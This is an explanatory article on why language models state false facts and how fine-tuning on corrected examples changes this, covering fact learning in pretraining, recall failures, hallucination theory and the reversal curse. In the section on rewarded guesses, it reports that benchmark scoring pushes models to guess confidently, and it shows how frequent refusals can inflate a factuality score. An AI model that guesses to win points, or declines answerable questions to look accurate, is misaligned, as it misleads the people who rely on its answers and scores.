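# How fine-tuning on corrected examples changes the factual errors of language models

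## What do pretraining and fine-tuning each give a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text piece by piece. When it answers a question, it sometimes produces a false statement that reads just like a true one, which researchers call a hallucination. To fix these errors, developers can fine-tune the model on corrected examples. They collect questions it got wrong, pair them with the right answers, and train it further on the pairs. How well this works depends a good deal on what the model had already learned, so it helps to know which part of training puts facts into a model and which part shapes how it answers.

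### Tokens, weights and gradient steps

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. It uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far. After "The capital of France is", a decent model gives "Paris" most of the probability and spreads the rest over tens of thousands of other tokens.

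Training compares those probabilities with real text. Each token carries a penalty, the loss:

loss = −log p(the token that actually came next)

If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it gave 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The training software then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss, and adjusts the weight a little in that direction. This is one gradient step, and pretraining consists of a huge number of them. The same weights hold the capital of France, French grammar and much else, so a step that makes one sentence more probable also changes the probabilities of other sentences.

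### The stages of training

Most commercial developers keep their training data private, so training is best studied in an open model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which come in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion weights. These models are small by 2026 standards, but the order of their training stages is common.

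Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage, using 5.9 trillion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 5.5 trillion for the larger one. Web pages make up 76% of the mix, academic documents 14% and computer code 7%. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks make up 0.04%. Most facts in the training data therefore probably come from ordinary web pages, in whatever wording and with whatever mistakes those pages contain.

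Midtraining comes next and uses 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected material. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this stage as a middle ground between pretraining and later task-specific training, and as a standard part of current pipelines. In Olmo 3, roughly 14% of the midtraining mix is synthetic question-and-answer text, 6% is instructions with responses, and 8% is worked reasoning. The model then trains on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to learn to handle long documents. The result is the base model, which can continue text but does not yet work well as an assistant.

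All training after that is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce target answers to prompts. The SFT set for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 holds about 2.27 million examples, and the model trains on it twice. Preference training then uses pairs of a better and a worse answer, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and the software rewards the good ones, such as a mathematical result that matches the known solution.

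Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data of the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining data. SmolLM3, another open model, had 37.5 billion tokens of post-training data and 8 trillion of pretraining data. SFT alone usually uses even less. PyTorch's *A Primer on LLM Post-Training* (2025), a tutorial for engineers, describes SFT datasets as having a few million examples at most and a few billion tokens.

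### How facts build up and fade

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked the process step by step and found that a model learns a fact gradually rather than from a single reading.

The researchers had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so that the facts could not have appeared in earlier training text. They then took saved copies of OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3, from partway through pretraining and resumed training, adding a passage to the batch of ordinary text every 100 steps, ten times in all. After that, training continued as normal. At each step they measured the probability that the model gave to the closing words of test sentences. Some sentences repeated the passage word for word, some reworded it, and some required the model to combine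 several of its statements.

The probability of the right words jumped after each exposure, then fell partway back as training moved on to other text, so each new exposure added to what remained. Word-for-word sentences gained the most and combined sentences the least.

To measure the fading, Chang and colleagues took the share of the gain that survives t steps after the last peak:

R(t) = (ℓ(t) − ℓ(before)) / (ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before))

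Here ℓ is the log probability of the right words, and "before" means before the first exposure. R starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the gain is gone. It fell in nearly a straight line against the logarithm of t, so each doubling of the time since the last exposure removed about the same fraction of the original gain, and most of the loss came early.

Ten identical copies of a passage produced a larger gain than ten paraphrases, but that gain faded faster, and the two reached a similar level by the end of the 2,000-step run. Developers already avoid heavy repetition for related reasons. Ettinger and colleagues cut their web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion by removing duplicates, then allowed back at most about seven copies of the best material.

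The 7-billion-parameter model also gained more from each exposure than a 1-billion-parameter one. A model further along in pretraining gained no more per exposure than the same model earlier on, so more pretraining does not seem to make a model learn faster. When the experimenters cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, they estimated that gains would disappear dozens of times sooner. This matters for fine-tuning, which usually runs on small batches.

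Chang and colleagues infer a "learnability threshold" from these results. If a fact appears so rarely that each gain fades before the next exposure, the gains never accumulate, however long pretraining lasts. This would explain why models do badly on obscure facts. The threshold is still a hypothesis, because it comes from extending fitted lines beyond the experiment. The study also measured probabilities rather than generated answers, so it doesn't show how many exposures a fact needs before the model will state it when asked.

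### Knowledge from one stage, behaviour from the other?

If facts need many exposures and fine-tuning is short, fine-tuning should mostly change something other than what the model knows. Zhou and colleagues proposed the best-known version of this idea in *LIMA* (2023). Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses and got a surprisingly capable assistant.

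The idea that a language model's factual knowledge comes from pretraining has held up fairly well. A thousand fine-tuning examples cannot contain much of what an assistant knows, so the model must have learned most of it earlier. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) reach a compatible view in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. In their controlled experiment, the model learned fine-tuning examples with new facts much more slowly than examples with facts it already knew.

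The hypothesis looks much too strong for abilities. Ettinger and colleagues report scores after each post-training stage for the 32-billion-parameter Instruct version of Olmo 3, the one for ordinary chat. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the model scored 8.2% after SFT and 57.9% after reinforcement learning, a gain that is hard to call superficial. On PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure, its score rose only from 23.7% to 25.0%.

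These stages concentrated on skills such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, so a PopQA score that stayed flat overall shows only that the model does not pick up facts as a by-product of such training. Between stages, the score rose to 28.5% after preference training and then fell back. In the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, it went from 16.5% to 20.7% and then down to 14.1%, on a test whose scores typically vary by less than 0.2 points between runs. Preference training probably made the model more likely to produce facts it already held, since training on chat, code and mathematics is unlikely to have taught it thousands of facts about minor novelists. Reinforcement learning then probably had the opposite effect. If so, fine-tuning can raise or lower factual accuracy without adding or removing much knowledge.

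Midtraining further blurs the line between pretraining and fine-tuning, because it can train a base model on billions of tokens of questions, answers and instructions before fine-tuning begins. For facts, "knowledge first, behaviour later" is still a useful approximation, but not a strict rule.

### What a corrected example looks like

One test question in the study by Gekhman and colleagues is "What is the capital of Toledo District?" The district is in Belize, and its capital is Punta Gorda. Their model sometimes answered Belmopan, the national capital.

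In a training file, the correction is a record with the question as the prompt and "Punta Gorda" as the target. The software adds markers for the start of the user's turn, the start of the assistant's turn and the end of the answer. The model processes the whole sequence, and the loss is the same as in pretraining except that, as the PyTorch tutorial explains, only the answer's tokens count towards it. The gradient step therefore makes "Punta Gorda" more probable after this question but does not train the model to write the question.

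The model's old answer, Belmopan, does not appear in the record, so its probability falls only because all the probabilities must add up to 1. Nothing in the record mentions Belize or shows that the old answer was wrong, let alone why. Preference training, by contrast, can include the wrong answer as the worse of two answers in a pair.

A corrected example can also be a long response with the false claims removed, such as a biography with two false sentences cut. Most of the remaining tokens have little to do with the error. They train the model in tone, length, layout and how much detail to give about a person.

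There are several ways to run the training. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of the model's weight matrices:

W′ = W + BA

W is the frozen matrix, B is a tall, thin matrix with r columns, and A is a short, wide matrix with r rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 8, the software trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4% as many. This saves memory, and removing BA restores the original model. However, BA also adds to what the layer computes for inputs unrelated to the facts in the training file.

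Continued pretraining returns to plain documents and computes the loss on every token, so developers can present a new fact in dozens of wordings and contexts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) consider it better suited than SFT to adding knowledge because a model needs extensive evidence to learn a new fact reliably. This fits what Chang and colleagues saw.

### How researchers score factual accuracy

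The usual measure for short questions is closed-book accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly from its weights, without documents or search. Gekhman and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer. They found that this strict measure correlates strongly with a softer score based on overlapping words.

Long answers need a different measure because they can be partly right. For example, a biography can give the right birthplace but the wrong career. Becker and colleagues use one language model to split each answer into separate claims and another to check each claim against retrieved sources. The supported-claim rate is the percentage of claims that the sources support, across all answers except refusals.

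FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the share of supported claims in each answer, averaged over all answers. The treatment of refusals can change the score greatly. In the version that Becker and colleagues use, a refusal counts as fully supported, so a model that declined every question would score 100.

Becker and colleagues asked models for biographies of 500 people. A model with standard SFT refused 4 times and had a FActScore of 34.1. Another, trained on answers with the claims the base model could not recall removed, refused 252 times and scored 76.4. Excluding refusals from both averages gives scores of about 34 and 52 (calculated from the published figures). Even this comparison favors the second model somewhat, because the people it declined to describe were mostly ones about whom the standard model hallucinated. The second model also produced only 2,561 supported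 claims in total, compared with 5,061 for the standard model. Becker and colleagues say that its higher score reflects a more conservative policy. A FActScore is hard to interpret without the number of refusals, and ideally the number of supported claims as well.

### What counts as known

A model may answer a question wrongly because it lacks the fact, or because it has stored the fact but doesn't produce it reliably. To distinguish these cases, Gekhman and colleagues developed SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), which sorts questions by how often a base model answers them correctly.

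A base model does not reliably answer questions, so the researchers put four solved examples of the same kind before each question. The choice of examples affects the answer, so they repeated this with ten random sets. For each set they took one greedy answer, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and 16 sampled answers, in which it picks tokens partly at random (at a temperature of 0.5, which still favours the likelier ones). This gives 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question. The table shows each category's rule, a real question from the study, and the category's share of the questions for PaLM 2-S, the Google base model they tested.

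| Category | Rule | Question (right answer) | Examples of the model's answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Ernest Holmes | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right, but not all | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Belmopan, Punta Gorda | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but at least one sampled answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | Greedy: film director, actor. Sampled: musician, journalist | 17% |
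| Unknown | No answer is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas | 36% |

The first three categories together make up the known facts. The line between WeaklyKnown and Unknown is the least reliable part of the scheme. Because there are few common occupations, a model that guesses 160 times may well produce "journalist" without associating it with Scott McGrew. Conversely, a fact that the model produces once in a thousand attempts will usually be labeled Unknown. The Benedict question is also ambiguous, since several American towns have that name. The categories are still useful as averages over thousands of questions, but these problems are a reason not to rely on the label of any single fact. The labels are also specific to one model, so a fact that is Unknown to PaLM 2-S may be HighlyKnown to a larger one.

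Corrected examples start from questions the model got wrong, so few of them are HighlyKnown, but they can come from any other category. The record for Toledo District would strengthen an answer the model already gives sometimes. The record for Benedict looks the same in the training file, with a short question and a short answer, but it would train the model to give an answer that never appeared in 170 attempts.

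## Why does a language model state false facts?

A language model may state a false fact because it lacks the correct one or because it fails to recall it, and even 170 wrong answers are not enough to tell which. If the fact is missing, a correction has to teach it to the model, but if the fact is already stored, the correction only has to make it easier to recall.

Models also make errors that have less to do with gaps in their knowledge. A model can learn a falsehood from its training text. It can also guess when it should decline to answer, because its training or testing rewarded guesses.

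### Separating missing facts from failed recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) designed a test that separates facts a model lacks from facts it fails to recall. With the help of a language model, they extracted 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

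To test storage, the researchers gave a model the Wikipedia text up to where Paterson's name appears and had it continue. In a second version, they ended the same text with a question. Both tasks resemble pretraining, so they give the model a good chance of producing whatever it stored. To test recall, they dropped the text and asked who the bassist was and which band he had formed, wording each question two ways. They call the questions about the band "reverse" because the article mentions the band before the bassist.

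The model answered each question eight times, and its score was the share of right answers among those a grader could mark as right or wrong. A fact counted as encoded if the model scored above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage tasks, and as known if it scored above 0.5 on all four recall questions. The researchers ran the recall questions with and without "thinking", in which the model writes intermediate text before its answer. They always tested storage without thinking, so that the model could not work out a fact it had not stored.

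The table gives the percentage of facts in each group for five of the 13 models tested. It leaves out a group of 1% or less, the facts that a model answered with thinking despite having failed the storage test.

| Model | Not stored | Stored but not recalled | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
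| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

When GPT-5 answered without thinking, it failed to recall about a third of the facts even though it had stored them. In the Gemma family, the larger model stored far more facts than the smaller one, but the share of facts it stored and could not recall was also larger.

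The definitions favor this result, since a fact counts as encoded after one success out of two but as known only after four out of four. For the larger models, reverse questions alone accounted for 40–50% of the failures without thinking. A model that names the bassist but not the band is therefore classified the same way as one that gets both wrong. The researchers also picked facts that models had probably met in training, so the 98% that Gemini 3 Pro encoded is not an estimate for facts in general. Still, nearly all the facts counted as encoded in the strongest models even when the researchers raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99.

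Calderon and colleagues compared recall on formal and conversational versions of their questions in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. The direction of the question mattered more. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. On multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the 13 models. The researchers conclude that the models hold the link in both directions but struggle to generate the answer in the reverse one. That seems plausible, although a model can sometimes pick the right option by ruling out the others.

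### Right answers that a model never gives

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for stored facts in the internal computations of three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, generated one more by greedy decoding, and added the right answer if the model had not produced it.

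They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones:

K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

The scores can come from the model's output, such as the probability it gives to an answer, or to the word "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. They can also come from a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. The researchers trained the probe on other questions, so it could not have learned the answers itself.

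One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples. K was 3/8 when the answers were ranked by output probability. It was 1 when they were ranked by the probe, which put both Volvo answers above every BMW answer.

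On average, the probe's K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. On 7.2% of the questions, the model also gave that answer a probability below 0.01.

So the model probably does contain some of the facts that SliCK would label Unknown. It is hard to say how many, because ranking the correct answer above the wrong ones on a list is easier than producing it. The models were also small, and Gekhman and colleagues did not test larger ones because of the cost.

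### What reasoning recovers

Reasoning before answering helps models recall some of these facts, even when a question needs no working out, such as "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared three models with reasoning switched on and off, which kept each model's stored knowledge the same. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured the share of questions with at least one right answer. Reasoning raised this share for every model and dataset, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

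Part of the gain came from extra computation. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. With its real reasoning, the model reached 27.9%. A single "Let me think." raised accuracy less than the repeated version, so the length mattered, not just the switch to reasoning mode.

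The rest of the benefit came from facts the model wrote down while reasoning. Without reasoning, it named Jitari Malla as the tenth king. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then extracted such facts from the reasoning, removed any statement that gave the answer away, and gave the list to the model with reasoning off. The model did better with the list than with meaningless text of similar length. When a question counted as correct if any of many attempts was right, these lists recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

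False facts in a model's reasoning make its final answer less likely to be right. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of final answers were right when every checkable fact in the reasoning was right, compared with 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Hard questions explain some of this gap, since they lead to more errors in both the reasoning and the answer, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

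Calderon and colleagues found a similar result with a different method. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, and at most about 20% of those that were not stored. Models may not make full use of thinking by default. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that reasoning models answer factual questions better when told to think step by step, although they do not need this instruction for mathematics.

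### Rare facts, then and now

Researchers long attributed models' errors on obscure facts to a failure to store those facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, and found that accuracy depends on this number. Larger models did better, but they estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to become competitive on questions with few such documents.

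The pattern still holds for recent models, although the explanation has changed. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-read and least-read fifths of the Wikipedia pages they used. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Multiplying these figures shows that it encoded and directly recalled about 84% of all popular facts and 60% of all rare ones. Most of that gap comes from recall. Letting the model think before answering roughly halved the recall gap.

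Page views only roughly indicate how often a fact appears in training data, and facts recorded in Wikipedia are not very obscure. A village's bus timetable or a private person's birthday may well be missing from the training data altogether. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of the field, also concludes that scaling has raised average performance while failures on low-frequency knowledge persist.

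### Why clean data still produces errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical argument about facts missing from the training data to show that a base model will state falsehoods even if every sentence in that data is true.

Their starting point is that generating true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. A model gives every possible statement a probability, so one can turn it into a true-or-false detector by accepting any statement above a certain cutoff. The detector then faces a test made up half of true statements and half of random false ones. The two error rates are related as follows:

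err ≥ 2 · err(detector) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that falls above the cutoff and the share of real text that does. If the detector does badly and the two subtracted terms are small, the model must produce many errors.

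Language models can state false facts when the true ones are missing from their training data and can't be inferred, as with birthdays. Suppose a training set has ten statements about birthdays: four about Einstein's, three about Marie Curie's, and one each about three private citizens. An estimator that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of statements about people who appear only once, here 3 in 10, as the chance that the next statement will be about someone new. If a model matches the data, about 30% of its birthday statements will therefore be about people missing from the training set. It can only guess their birthdays and will be right about once in 365 times, so almost 30% of its birthday statements will be false. The errors are mostly about these missing people, and the people who appear once are used to estimate how often the missing people come up.

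A model could avoid these errors by repeating only what it had seen. All its output would then lie above the cutoff, but only about 70% of real text would. That makes δ about 0.3, and the bound drops to zero. But Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the size of a slope of the pretraining loss. When δ isn't zero, the model can lower its loss by shifting probability between statements above and below the cutoff, so pretraining pushes δ towards zero and leads the model to make these errors.

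Ten statements are far too few for the actual theorem. With N training examples, a share s of facts seen once, and |E| wrong answers per question, it holds with at least 99% probability that

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For s = 20%, 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, the lower bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% for a well-calibrated model. With one million examples, it falls to about 8%.

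The theorem assumes that the training data is true, that each fact has one right answer with one fixed wording, and that users ask about the same mix of things that the training data covers. The researchers argue that dropping these assumptions would only raise the error rate. The theorem also assumes that the answers are random and unrelated to each other, and it is less clear that dropping this assumption would raise the error rate. A person's name often hints at their nationality, for example, so a model can guess many real facts more accurately than it can guess birthdays.

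The bound also applies only to models that are calibrated in this sense, as base models tend to be. Kalai and colleagues argue that not every language model must hallucinate. A program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, and fine-tuning can move a model partway toward this behavior.

*Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out limits of the 2024 framework by Kalai and Vempala from which this argument developed. That framework had no prompts, and it defined a fact as a statement that can occur in the source of the training documents. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 paper addresses much of this objection by adding prompts and "I don't know" answers and by letting a statement be valid without appearing in the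 data.

A bigger limitation for corrections is that the birthday theorem explains little about a model's failure to recall facts it has stored. Most of the strong models' failures in the WikiProfile test were of this kind. Kalai and colleagues do allow for errors caused by a poor model rather than missing data. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one.

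### Absorbed falsehoods and rewarded guesses

Training data contains false statements, and the pretraining loss does not distinguish them from true ones. If four out of five pages give the same wrong year for an event, the loss is lowest when the model gives that year a probability of 0.8. Kalai and colleagues list this cause under "garbage in, garbage out" and cite earlier work in which models repeated errors from their training data. They add that post-training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

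The share of errors with this cause is unknown. Calderon and colleagues may have counted some of them as recall failures, since a model could complete the Wikipedia sentence correctly and still give a more widespread false version when asked about the fact without that text.

A model that doesn't know a fact could decline to answer, so missing knowledge alone doesn't explain why it states a false one. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They blame the way developers test models. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even a 1-in-365 guess scores better than declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way,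 and developers who tune their models for high scores will tend to favour models that guess. If wrong answers lost points, guessing would score better on average only when the model was likely enough to be right.

The arithmetic is correct, but Kalai and colleagues infer that benchmarks affect how models behave. They did not train models under different scoring rules and compare them.

### What a correction could do about each cause

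A single error can have several causes. A model usually states a false birthday because it lacks the date and also tends to guess, and a correction that supplies the date addresses only the missing fact. The signs in the table are rough, because a model that lacks a fact can also settle on one plausible guess and repeat it.

| Cause | Typical sign | What a corrected example could do |
|---|---|---|
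| The model never stored the fact | It fails even with the original text before it, and its wrong answers often vary | Start to teach the fact, though one short record is little evidence to learn from |
| The model stored the fact but does not recall it | It succeeds with more context, with answer options or after reasoning | Make an existing answer more probable for this question, perhaps without helping the reverse question |
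| The model absorbed a falsehood | It gives the same wrong answer again and again | Compete with the many training documents that repeat the falsehood; a preference pair can also push the false answer down directly |
| Training or testing rewarded guesses | It gives a specific answer where it has little to go on | Fix this one answer and leave the tendency to guess in place, unless the target is "I don't know" |

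## Does a corrected answer stick, and how far does it carry?

The corrected example for "Where is Benedict located?" pairs the question with "Hubbard County", an answer that PaLM 2-S never gave in 170 attempts. With enough repetition, the model will learn it. When Gekhman and colleagues ran 50 passes over their training files, the model ended up answering every question in them correctly, though it learned the Unknown ones more slowly. But a developer usually also wants the correction to hold when users word the question differently, ask it the other way round, or ask something else that depends on the answer. The correction should also last through later training, which the model will probably go through.

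### What one training step does

A model's last layer computes a score for each possible continuation, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Here z(i) is the score of option i, and the sum runs over all options. The loss on a corrected example is −log p(right answer), which equals the logarithm of that sum minus the score of the right answer. Its gradient with respect to each score is therefore

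gradient(i) = p(i) − y(i)

where y(i), the target, is 1 for the right answer and 0 for everything else. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient. The right answer's score goes up by more the less probable it was, and each wrong answer's score goes down in proportion to its probability.

In an invented example, a model has only three possible answers to the Benedict question, and the software can adjust their scores directly with a step size of 1.

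| Answer | Probability before | Gradient | After one step | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| New Mexico | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Hubbard County (right) | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

After one step, the right answer, Hubbard County, still ranks last. New Mexico has become more probable even though its score fell by 0.39, because Louisiana's fell by 0.60. About half of the probability that Louisiana lost went to New Mexico, which is also wrong. Hubbard County takes three steps to rank first.

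As with the Toledo District record, nothing in the target shows that the model made an error. If the model had already given Hubbard County a probability of 0.99, the record would be identical and only the size of the adjustment would differ. Louisiana's score falls only because it is probable under the model. The score of any other probable answer would also fall, including "Minnesota", which would be a true answer because Hubbard County is there.

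In practice, an answer is usually several tokens long, and each token competes with tens of thousands of others. The software also can't adjust the scores directly, only the weights that produce them, which other questions share. Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, give a rough formula for what one training step on dataset B does to the loss on dataset A:

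change in loss on A ≈ −η (g_A · g_B)

g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive and the step improves A as well. If they point in opposite directions, A gets worse. A single correction can therefore help with a reworded question, do nothing for the reverse question and damage an unrelated fact. Nobody can tell which of these will happen by reading the record, so researchers have to test it.

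### Asking in other words

A model can memorise a sentence perfectly and still be unable to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* with small models trained from scratch on one six-sentence biography for each of 100,000 invented people. The biographies covered date and city of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, which taught the question format, and asked the same questions about the other half.

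When the training data had one biography per person, repeated hundreds of times, the model recited the biographies almost without error but correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half of the people. Neither a model more than five times larger nor 1,350 passes over the data solved the problem. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order. It reached 41% with new wording alone and 70% with five shuffled versions of the same sentences.

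To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each person's details from the model's internal activations at different points in a biography. For the model trained on single biographies, the classifier predicted the employer from the name only about 2% of the time. It succeeded only when it used the activations at the word just before the employer. The model had apparently learned which employer follows a certain date, city, university and subject, rather than which employer belongs to each person. For the model trained on varied biographies, the classifier could predict nearly every detail as soon as the name appeared.

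A short question-and-answer record avoids the worst of this problem because it puts the answer right after the subject and words the question the way people ask it. A fact inside a long corrected response is more at risk, since the model may learn it as the continuation of the sentences before it.

The 9.7% figure probably overstates the problem for a commercial model, though. The models in the experiment were trained only on biographies, while a commercial model's training data describes millions of people and places in many wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li found that training on varied biographies of some people also improved the answers about people who had only one biography.

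### Asking the other way round

Fine-tuning on the Benedict record trains a model to write "Hubbard County" after a question about Benedict, but models rarely learn from this to write "Benedict" after a question about Hubbard County unless they are also trained to do so.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (*The Reversal Curse*, 2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, for example that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". The name always came before the description in 30 of the facts and always after it in another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. They then asked the model new questions in both directions and counted exact matches.

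| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because a long description is harder to match exactly than a name, but that doesn't explain the zeros. When the researchers looked at the probabilities behind the reversed answers, the right name was no more probable than a random name from the training set, so the training had no detectable effect in that direction.

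Berglund and colleagues tried to remove the effect by adding other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn the pattern. They also enlarged the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 examples, changed the training settings and switched to a Llama model, but none of this helped. They then trained Llama models on instructions about how to answer certain questions. The models answered more than 80% of the test questions correctly when the instruction gave the question before the answer, but less than 7% when it gave the answer first.

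The evidence from real facts is weaker. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given one of the parents it had named, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Its training data is private, and most text about these parents presumably starts from the famous child. Calderon and colleagues measured a much smaller gap in GPT-5 on facts it had stored. Pretraining documents probably state many of those facts in both orders. A corrected example usually states its fact in only one order, so the newer result gives little reason to expect that training on a single example will also teach the reverse.

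The training method also affects how well a model handles reversal. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, by Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), proposes training on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. This largely helps with reversal but doubles the number of training tokens. According to *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model with a different training objective from Llama's, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. A modified fine-tuning method then raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

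It is simpler for someone writing corrections to add the reverse question as another record. This works well for a director and a film. It works less well for Benedict, because Hubbard County contains many other places, and a record naming only Benedict would train the model towards an incomplete answer.

### Drawing conclusions from a trained fact

These failures are more surprising because the models can reason about reversals. When a prompt contains the fact in one direction, the model can usually answer in the other. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with putting the same documents in the prompt, although for the largest sets the prompt included only an eighth of them.

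The model did almost perfectly on reversals about Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities when the facts were in its prompt, but scored near zero when it had been fine-tuned on them instead. The test compared the probability the model gave the right name with the probabilities it gave three wrong ones. The fine-tuned model always gave higher probability to names it had seen as answers during training, whatever the question.

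Another test used syllogisms made of nonsense words, so that nothing from pretraining could help. For example, "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" imply that all troff are yomp. The fine-tuned model did better than chance, possibly because word association is enough for some forms of syllogism. The model did much better when the statements were in the prompt.

The gap was smaller when the facts were connected to one another. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced their names and properties with invented words, and spread the facts over 2,200 short articles. Fine-tuning now produced some correct reversals, perhaps because the model could infer the answer from related facts. If it has learned that eagles have wings, for example, it has some reason to link eagles with birds even without the reversed sentence. Prompting still gave better results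 overall. Neither method did well when the articles stated only which larger category something belonged to and the model had to work out what followed from that.

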